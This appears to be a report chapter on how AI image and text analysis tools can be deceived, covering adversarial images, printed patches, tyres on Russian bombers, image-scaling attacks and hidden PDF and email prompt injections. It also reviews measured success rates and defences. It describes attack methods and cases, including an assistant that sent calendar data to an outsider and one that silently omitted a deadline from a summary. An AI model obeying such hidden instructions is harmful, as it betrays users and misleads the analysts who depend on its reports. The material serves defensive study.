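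Training could help an operator with visible changes. People in one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments got better with practice at matching static-like patterns to the classifier's labels, and an analyst might similarly learn to report odd textures. Changes that nobody can see are a different problem, and training won't help much with them. Someone has to compare the image with a clean copy, or the tool's output with what an operator sees in the image.

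### Current vision-language models

Closed models are vulnerable even though their developers do not release their internal numbers. Jia and colleagues built their attack on five public models and tried it on eleven closed ones, using the same 1,000 pairs of source and target images for each. They limited the change to each source image to 16 brightness steps. Each closed model described the altered image and the target image, and another model scored how similar the descriptions were. An attack counted as a success if the score was at least 0.5 out of 1.

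| Developer | Success against earlier models | Success against models tested in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; Terra: 59.6%; Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted the attack somewhat better than its older ones, and Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but Google's newest model in the test did slightly worse than its predecessors. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which used a different attack, also found the GPT-5 series more robust than GPT-4.1. Attacks have also improved. M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded on average 34.8 per cent of the time against the six earlier models in the table, while Jia and colleagues' method succeeded 75 per cent of the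 time with the same limit on changes to the image.

Cleaning an image before it reaches the model helps only partly. In a smaller test on the six earlier models, the attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time without any defence. Ordinary JPEG compression lowered this to 80.3 per cent, and the best of six cleaning methods lowered it to 58.7 per cent. An agency therefore can't count on routine compression to remove an attack.

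An attacker may not need to query the target model either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, blanked out parts of each image, asked an open model to describe the result, and used the answers to decide where to concentrate the changes. Without querying the target models, they succeeded on 93 per cent of images against GPT-5, 81 per cent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target model 121 times per image added only four to six percentage points. A company that monitors for suspicious queries would therefore not detect preparation for the attack when it is done without them.

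Models that reason at length before answering were also vulnerable. The attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o3 and 60 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. It worked less often when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed only smaller changes, so a deceiver may have to choose between a change that is harder to see and one that works more often. The usual limit of 16 steps equals the largest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments, and a careful viewer might notice a change of that size.

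These success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used only 100 image pairs and counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success. An earlier attack by Jia's team, tested in both papers, succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash 34 per cent of the time in Jia and colleagues' test and 84 per cent in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. The looser threshold might explain that increase, but against Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same attack succeeded less often in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, at 20 per cent compared with 47.4. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work against a particular fielded tool.

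Attacks also now take less computation. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a small network to produce a promising first version of the change to an image, which an existing attack then refined. Against six open models, 50 refining steps from this starting point succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for 300 steps from a random one. The trained starting point also raised the success rate of the strongest version of the attack by 4.4 percentage points against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the attack can work on these newer models too. The paper presents the technique partly as a defence, for example to protect faces in photographs from automated analysis, but it would also save computation for a deceiver with thousands of images to alter.

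All these attacks change what a model recognises in a picture, whereas instructions hidden in an image exploit a model's tendency to follow text.

### Overhead imagery

Overhead images differ from everyday photographs, and attacks designed for one may work poorly on the other. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GeoThreat* on two public collections of aerial and satellite scenes. Against GPT-5-mini, M-Attack succeeded 11.8 per cent of the time when the source images came from one collection and the targets from the other, and 20.4 per cent when the collections were swapped. Their own method, which also matches local details between the two images, succeeded 50.0 and 70.6 per cent of the time.

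Two models built for overhead imagery, GeoChat and TeoChat, did no better. The same method succeeded against them 70.8 to 75.0 per cent of the time. In one example, altered images of a residential area led models to describe car parks and cars. An analyst who opened the images would still see houses, but a search for residential areas in a database of model-written descriptions would not return the images.

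Fu and colleagues altered image files directly to make a model describe an entire scene, such as a beach or a port, as something else. A launcher fills only a small part of a satellite image, and a deceiver may only need the model to leave it out of the description. *GeoThreat* did not test this, which could be easier or harder than making the model describe houses as a car park.

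## Patches, tyres and paint tested outside the laboratory

A deceiver who cannot reach the image file has to alter the scene, and the alteration has to survive printing, sunlight, distance and the camera. Few teams have tested this outdoors on overhead imagery, and their results differ widely. Printed patches had almost no effect in one test but lowered a detector's confidence score for a car by as much as 80 per cent in another.

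### RAND's study of 2022

The fullest public test comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could realistically use adversarial examples against US military systems. The study is now four years old, and the detectors it used were not new at the time.

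The work centres on an imagined case in the near future. US forces use three kinds of sensor to look for one valuable enemy asset: ordinary cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept communications. AI tools screen the material from each sensor, a fusion system weighs the detections, and people check only what the tools have flagged. The enemy can either hide the asset or swamp the reviewers with decoys.

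Zhang and colleagues tested only hiding and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They also excluded tampering with image files, because an enemy who had broken into the network could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

### How much the attacker has to know

The first experiment ran entirely on a computer. The team trained a small classifier to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker was assumed to know about the classifier. An attacker without a copy of the classifier had to work from a substitute.

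| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so every version of the attack left the classifier close to useless. An attacker who knew nothing did only ten percentage points worse than an informed one. When the team also blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

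Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its training data and model parameters, though they concede that leaks gave the attacker only a minor advantage here. This may be because the images in the dataset are very similar, so any two models trained on them may turn out much alike. Military imagery is more varied and harder to obtain, so an enemy's substitute model might resemble the real detector much less.

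Two defences had serious drawbacks. One split the training data into three, trained a separate model on each part, and switched models if one leaked. But models trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on everything. The other defence, scrambling the pixels before classification, worked much better against the attack but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

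### The Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a drone shot 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The main patches were four feet square, and the team fixed them to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details.

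The team then searched the video with three detectors it had trained: one on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, a military vehicle. It had computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which gave the attacker the best possible chance.

They first pasted the patches into image files. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which rises when the detector finds objects, draws accurate boxes around them and labels them correctly, and falls when it makes false detections. The larger patches cut the aircraft-photograph detector's score from 45 per cent to zero and the Humvee detector's from 71 per cent to 2. The satellite detector scored only 5 per cent before any attack, so its fall to 2 per cent means little. Patches of random pixels had a much smaller effect.

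In the same results, however, the Humvee detector's average recall, the share of real objects that it finds, fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. The patch had ruined the detector's score mainly by adding false detections, which would do very little to help someone hide a vehicle.

Printed patches did worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors at about 100 feet, causing the software to draw two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole vehicle. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended, and they call the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". The two accounts are compatible, because the two boxes still showed where the Jeep was.

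Scale seems to have been the main problem. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still produced many false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the effect. But in a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect. A patch computed on satellite images corresponded to a square 48 metres across, and the team printed it 1.2 metres across, about forty times smaller. Changes in the drone's height then altered the patch's apparent size again.

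The test therefore shows that a patch of the wrong size fails, but it is weaker evidence about a patch computed for the right camera at the right height. Hartnett and colleagues trained some patches over a range of sizes, but this did not improve the results. They also caution that they had limited resources and did not search the possible settings systematically.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work from realistic surveillance distances, which would rule it out for anything that moves. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a four-foot patch fills about four pixels by four, too few to carry a detailed pattern. The limit is less clear for aircraft, because a long lens enlarges the patch together with the vehicle, so height is only a rough guide to how many pixels the patch fills. The deceiver also can't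 choose the angle from which the enemy sees the patch.

### One correct frame in a hundred

Even a patch that nearly always works may not hide a vehicle from a video camera. Suppose it fools the detector in 99 per cent of frames. The detector still finds the vehicle in one frame in a hundred, and at 30 frames a second, the average interval between correct detections is:

1 / (30 × (1 − 0.99)) = 3.3 seconds

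Zhang and colleagues think this is often enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle accurately. Their estimate assumes that errors in different frames are independent, in which case the chance of at least one correct detection in ten seconds (300 frames) is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Neighbouring frames of real video look almost the same, however, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. A minute of video would still contain 18 correct frames on average, but they might all fall within the same 0.6 seconds, perhaps as the vehicle turns a corner, leaving the software with nothing to follow for the rest of the minute. Software that waits for several detections in a row to reduce false alarms would ignore isolated correct frames but might react to a burst of them.

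The estimate also applies only to video. Against a single satellite photograph, a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would hide the vehicle 99 times in a hundred.

### Radar, voices and combined sensors

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes collected by a moving sensor, and it works at night. Paint and printed patterns don't help against it, because the deceiver has to change how much radar energy returns. A corner reflector, made of three metal faces joined at right angles, is a cheap way to do this. It sends the signal straight back, and a foot-wide reflector can produce a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

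Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors and added them to an existing collection of radar scenes, made by placing real images of military vehicles on larger backgrounds. Their detector's mean average precision was 57 per cent on unaltered scenes and 32 per cent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent.

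The retraining result helps only a defender who has noticed the trick. Reflectors are easy to notice because ordinary image software can pick out bright spots, and a cluster of them may prompt someone to send a camera. Larger reflectors might cover a whole scene, though the team did not test them. A transmitter that feeds false echoes to the radar could mislead people as well as software, but it would exploit the radar rather than the AI tool.

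In the signals experiment, crude changes to the audio reduced accuracy more than a sophisticated one did. A speaker-recognition system identified Mandarin speakers from voice clips with 82 per cent accuracy. An adversarial change that people could not hear lowered this to 70 per cent. Adding static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the clip's sampling rate, which removed some of the sound's detail, lowered it to 32 per cent. Reducing the sampling rate by only a tenth still lowered accuracy considerably, and listeners didn't notice the change.

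The comparison is not quite fair, because the adversarial change was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. It did very well against transcription software. Zhang and colleagues used it to make software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But it required full knowledge of the software and failed when they sent the sound over a radio.

Combining sensors makes hiding harder, since a printed patch does not affect a radar image or an intercepted call. Zhang and colleagues did not build a fusion system, but they warn that one can still fail and cite a fatal accident. In March 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. Two of the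 car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

They therefore recommend software that tracks each object over time and matches new detections to it, whatever the current label. A majority vote among three sensors has another weakness, because a deceiver needs to fool only two of them.

### Why fool only the machine?

The RAND team objects to adversarial patches mainly because simpler methods are often cheaper and work better. Fooling only the software makes little sense if the deceiver can fool people as well. A camouflage net hides a launcher from both, and the deceiver doesn't need a copy of the detector to use it. Hartnett and colleagues note that a printed patch may stop a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign, but so will covering the sign with a plastic sheet or knocking it down.

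The objection is strong where people look at the scene, but much weaker where they never do, because fooling them then gains the deceiver nothing extra. In RAND's own hypothetical case, people review only what the tools flag, so nobody would see an asset the tools had missed. The choice between a net and a patch then depends on cost and convenience. Crews have to remove a net before a launcher can drive off, while a painted pattern can stay on.

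The other exception is a change that must seem innocent. Any passer-by can see that a lorry under a net in a city street is important, and the same is true of a road sign under a plastic sheet. A decal that resembles a company logo might not attract such attention. It would also be useful where inspectors, neighbours or the enemy's agents can see the vehicle from the ground. However, the brightly coloured patches in RAND's test would not pass as ordinary markings, and the deceiver has less freedom to make a pattern effective if it must also look ordinary.

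### Printed patches seen from 40 and 60 metres

A study from Incheon National University in South Korea reaches a more favourable verdict on patches. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, a detector released in 2018. They assumed full knowledge of it. Software adjusted the patch, step by step, to make this loss as small as possible:

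L(P) = max(S) + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P)

P is the patch, and S is the set of objectness scores across an image, each measuring the detector's confidence that an object is present. The first term is the highest of these scores, so the software always works on the most confident detection. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and including it favours smooth areas over fine speckle that a distant camera would blur. The weights δ and γ, here 0.01 and 2.5, set how much printability and smoothness count relative to hiding the car.

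Woo and Lee tried a patch on the car's roof and three long strips on the ground around the car. In the digital test the strips lowered the detector's scores by 85.51 per cent on average, and the roof patch by 72.59 per cent. Random patterns in the same positions lowered them by about 21 and 29 per cent.

Some smoothing made the strips more effective, but too much reduced the benefit. In a version that the team trained with simulated weather, the reduction was 33 per cent without the smoothness term, 81 per cent at a weight of 1 and 47 per cent at a weight of 40, which smoothed the patch to almost a single colour.

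Woo and Lee also conclude that training with simulated rain, snow and fog made patches less effective, but their figures are mixed. The weather-trained strips lowered objectness scores by 79 per cent, less than the strips trained without weather. But they were slightly better at reducing the detector's mean average precision, which fell from 56 per cent with no patch to 4.9 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the strips trained without weather.

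Woo and Lee's results for printed patches come from an earlier field test. They credit the results to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a study from Adelaide that used the same loss function, and the figures match row by row. Du and colleagues printed roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

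For each car, they divided the average objectness score with the patch by the average without the patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Scene and patch | Ratio of scores with and without the patch |
|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, strips on the ground | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, roof patch, blue car | 0.21 |
| Car park, roof patch, grey car | 0.51 |
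| Car park, roof patch, white car | 0.75 |

The strips, which did best in computer tests, did worse than the roof patch outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement and the background, while a roof patch moves with the car. But strips leave the car unaltered, and Du and colleagues point out that a driver can pull into a pattern already on the ground.

Both heights are above the 100 feet, or 30 metres, at which RAND's patches stopped working. Du and colleagues' patches probably worked at these heights because the team computed each one on hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height, and scaled it to its real printed size. A deceiver defending a fixed site might be able to take similar photographs from above, but would still have to guess the enemy's camera, height and detector.

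The car park results are also weaker than they look. The patch lowered the white car's score by roughly 25 per cent. A detector that scores a car at 0.9 and flags anything above 0.5 would still flag it after that reduction. Du and colleagues printed no random patterns for comparison. In their digital test of the car park, random patterns lowered scores by 51 per cent, about as much as the printed patch lowered the grey car's. Only the blue car's reduction, of 79 per cent, was clearly larger, and its scores were lower to begin with. In the side street, the printed roof patches lowered scores much more than the digital random patterns did.

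### A decal test from September 2026

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to deal with the printing problem before computing the patch. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than those specified. They then limited the software to colours the printer could produce.

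Most of the evidence comes from simulated aerial images of three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. The researchers compared each patch with an ordinary design of the same size, because anything stuck on a roof can disturb a detector. One segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to vehicles, failed on 77 per cent of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried a patch, compared with 17 per cent when they carried the ordinary design.

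The patches had little effect on the four detectors. The computed patch never raised a detector's miss rate by more than about 2.6 percentage points over the ordinary design. On the box truck, both computed patches helped a segmentation model mark out more of the truck than before. A plain grey square had the same effect, probably because the model had found the truck's featureless roof hard to recognise and any object on it helped.

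For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. A small car close up fills as many pixels as a real one further away, so the substitution is reasonable, although it cannot reproduce haze or a drone's vibration. No decal succeeded. With no successes in n trials, the highest success rate still consistent with the result is:

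p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low. The reported limit was 13.3 per cent, which corresponds to 21 trials at the usual α of 0.05. The simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent, just below that limit, so the decals may work about as well as the simulation predicted or not at all. A larger test would be needed to tell which.

All these tests of printed patterns used visible light. No comparable field test of patches against overhead infrared or radar detectors appears to be public, and RAND only simulated its reflectors. The gap matters more for infrared than for radar. Armies have long used reflectors and jammers against radar sensors themselves, while the best-known recent attempts to disrupt image-matching software in war seem to have targeted infrared seekers.

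### Tyres on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Better images showed that the coverings were car or lorry tyres. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, The War Zone counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft with tyres along the upper fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tyres along the wings.

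The timing suggested that the tyres were meant to counter Ukraine's Neptune anti-ship missile. Ukraine had just adapted it to strike targets on land, and had first used it that way on 23 August. According to a Ukrainian official, satellite navigation takes the missile to the area, where an infrared seeker compares what it detects with a stored image of the target. Missiles of this kind generally abandon the attack if there is no match. Tyres could prevent a match by breaking up the bomber's outline in infrared.

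At a public event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose in putting tyres on its aircraft.

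Moore's remark supports a narrower claim. In the passage, she did not name Russia or give any figures. She was talking about models that search imagery for aircraft, whereas The War Zone's proposed explanation concerned a missile that compares the scene with a stored picture. Tyres might disrupt one but not the other. Still, an official in her position had good reason to know how such models behave, so her remark is better evidence than guesswork from satellite photographs.

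No public measurement shows that the tyres protected an aircraft. When they first appeared, The War Zone called their effectiveness unknown and noted that Engels-2 was beyond the Neptune's claimed range of about 250 miles unless Ukraine modified the missile further. Photographs later showed tyres on other types of aircraft, including an Su-34, so Russian commanders evidently thought them worth using. But tyres are so cheap that even a small chance of success might justify them. Their drawbacks are that crews must take them off before each flight and put them back afterwards, and that they would feed any fire a small drone started.

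RAND's objection does not hold in the case of the tyres. Anyone looking at the satellite pictures could still recognise a bomber, but no operator is looking when a missile picks its own target in the last seconds of flight.

Moore was concerned with how quickly the defender could adapt. A user who spots tyres can label new examples and have the model retrained. But if that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Zhang and colleagues had assumed a much faster defender. They thought software updates could take only hours once developers had a fix, and argued that an adversarial trick would become useless once the defender discovered it. How long a trick like tyres stays useful may therefore depend less on how well it works at first than on how often the other side updates its models.

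### Paint on the Black Sea Fleet

Warships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet appeared with large parts painted black in 2023, around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow. This British-French cruise missile identifies its target by matching infrared images in its final approach. The War Zone thinks the crews used infrared-suppressing paint, and that the aim was very likely to break up the ship's outline so that the missile's software could not make a match.

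Unlike tyres, paint does not have to be removed before use, so it can stay on while the ship is at sea. The patches in the printed tests depend on a pattern computed for one model, but dark paint that changes a ship's apparent shape might disturb any software that relies on outlines. It could also make the ship harder for people to recognise at a distance.

There is less evidence for the ships than for the bombers. Moore did not mention ships, and the evidence consists of photographs of the paint, its timing and an inference about its purpose. No public comparison shows whether the paint or the tyres worked. Such a comparison would need to measure how often missiles with this kind of seeker missed treated and untreated targets, and separate misses caused by the seeker from those caused by jamming, air defences or mechanical failure.

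## Files and signals that show software one thing and people another

Before an AI model receives a picture, a report or a radio signal, other software usually shrinks the picture, extracts the report's text or decodes the signal. A deceiver who knows how that step works can make its output differ from what the operator sees on screen. The model may then give a wrong answer even though it interprets its input correctly, so retraining it does not help, though that is the usual response to tricks like placing tyres on an aircraft's wing.

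No public case shows such a method fooling a military analysis tool. The known targets are commercial AI products, email users, a court and public ship-tracking sites. The closest military case involves false warship tracks on public sites, but no public evidence shows that any navy's software accepted them. Armed forces would probably classify a successful case, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

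### Images that change when software shrinks them

Many vision models accept only one size of image, often about 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures first. The simplest method copies one pixel from each small block and discards the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, gives the example of a four-by-four-pixel picture shrunk to two by two. Only four of the original pixels determine the result, so the attacker can put anything in the other twelve.

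The larger the original picture, the smaller the share of its pixels an attacker has to change. Shrinking a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 in this way keeps one pixel in a hundred, so an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small image and leaves 99 per cent of the original unchanged. Other scaling methods average neighbouring pixels but give some far more weight than others, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the attack to this unequal weighting.

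In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated the process. They made a picture that looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image service labelled it a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent. These companies did not reveal how they shrank images, but only a few methods are in common use, so the team could find the right one by trial.

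RAND's objection to patches also applies here, because someone who controls an image file could erase a launcher from it and fool people as well as software. A scaling attack is more useful when the picture must look harmless to a person but carry a message to a language model.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated an attack that hides written instructions in pictures. The words become legible only when the picture is shrunk. When a user gave one of these pictures to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, it sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The settings allowed the assistant to use connected services without asking for confirmation. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers. Vertex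 showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model the shrunken one, so the user could not see the instructions on the screen.

The attack succeeds more often if the attacker can adjust the picture in response to the model's answers. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report that this method succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed pictures.

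*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that does not depend on discarded pixels. The team used an image generator to blend words into busy textures such as foliage and fabric. They tested 300 pictures on four commercial models and counted a success when a model did not report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the team shrank the picture.

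| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore works well only when a system shrinks pictures drastically. The test also did not show that people would miss the words, because only models judged the full-size pictures. Models that read the words seldom acted on them. When the team put the pictures on web pages that AI agents were using, GPT-4o reported the hidden text in 30 per cent of trials but took a related action in only 3.7 per cent. With pictures from a simpler method, it took a related action in 1.7 per cent.

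The two versions need different defences. Area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block, removes most of the attacker's advantage in the older attack. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) developed a defence that they say stops all variants of that attack. Against the woven words, area scaling lowered the success rate only from 68 to 67 per cent. Zhao and colleagues compared the full-size picture with nine smaller copies and rejected it if text appeared only in the copies. This cut the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15 per cent after they had adapted the attack to the defence. It wrongly rejected none of 110 clean pictures, but it requires ten checks on every image.

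To notice a scaling attack, an operator would have to look at the small copy that the model received. Analysts have little reason to do so in ordinary work, because they enlarge a picture when they want a better view. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If images must be shrunk, it recommends always showing users the version the model receives.

The risk to a detector searching satellite images is probably small. A deceiver on the ground does not control the image file, and developers have good reason not to shrink images so much that a launcher disappears. A general-purpose model that describes photographs collected from social media is at greater risk.

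### Documents with text that people cannot see

A PDF can contain text that readers won't see because it is white on white, too small to notice or beyond the page's edge, but software that extracts the words can still pick it up. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several common tools with white and tiny text. Every tool that worked from the PDF's source passed the hidden words on as ordinary text.

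If the hidden words are an instruction and a language model follows it, that is a prompt injection. The instruction doesn't have to look hostile. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that appeared only in the extracted text. Both noticed something odd about the document but still answered the sixth question.

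People have already tried the method outside the laboratory. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes instructions hidden in scientific papers to influence AI-assisted reviews, and job applicants who put white text in their résumés. In 2026 a plaintiff in New York hid commands in three-point white type in a court filing, telling any AI system that read it to side with him. Strange white gaps on the page exposed the commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically, SC Media reported in *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026).

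*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that try to manipulate the recipient with the visible message and the recipient's AI assistant with hidden instructions. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) warns that investigators who work from open sources will face prompt injection too, but this is a forecast rather than a reported case.

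### How often hidden instructions work

The test closest to an intelligence summary comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then received a normal-looking summary that omitted the deadline.

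The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly what action the model had to take, advantages a real attacker might not have. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a real attacker can practise in private and use only the attack that works best.

Success rates were higher in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gave models longer computing tasks and hid instructions in the files and other material they would come across. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded between 3.2 and 41.9 per cent of the time, with an average of 19.6 per cent. The average includes several small or old models, so it overstates how vulnerable the best current ones are.

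Repeated attempts matter more than any single rate. The figures below come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later one. The tests differed, so the rows do not form a single trend.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
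| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general test | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38 per cent, after ten attempts and over 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured figure after a hundred was 63 per cent, which suggests that attacks on some tasks failed however often the attacker tried. An adversary who can feed hundreds of documents into an agency's collection should still expect some to work against a model with those rates.

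The best models have since become much harder to fool. In Anthropic's tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, by the formula used for the decal test. Anthropic calls a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an outside benchmark for such attacks. However, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

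### Finding hidden text

Many defences examine the extracted text, but extraction removes the evidence that some of it was invisible. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25 per cent of the injected files in the test set. A detector that also used the PDF's structure, such as text colour and position, caught 971 of 973.

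The detector also wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or 4 per cent. In a collection of 10,000 reports of which ten carried hidden instructions, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms alongside the ten real ones. The test files were also artificial and one page long, and the detector did worse on some methods missing from its training data. When the message was an acrostic, the detector ranked the injected file as more suspicious than its harmless version only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. *PhantomLint* (2025), another detector for hidden prompts, reports a very low false-alarm rate and worked on real documents.

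Telling the model to distrust what it reads can also help. In a subset of Nguyen and colleagues' tests where attacks often worked, stricter instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, though some models then did their intended tasks less well. With separate guard models, the rate was about 44 per cent.

Another common defence is to require the user's approval before the software sends an email or deletes a file. This would have stopped the theft of calendar data, but it offers little protection to someone reading a summary, because the software can leave out a brigade without taking any action that needs approval.

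An operator can discover the omission by reading the original report, and can often find its cause by copying the whole document into a plain-text editor, but ordinary work gives them little reason to do either. In the court case, someone was looking at the page itself. Opening the original would not help with a planted source, because the falsehood is in the visible text. Asking the model may not help either, because a compromised model can give a misleading explanation.

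### Ships that appear where they are not

Ships above a certain size must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the messages, and software turns them into tracks. The reported position comes from the ship's own equipment, and no one has necessarily checked it.

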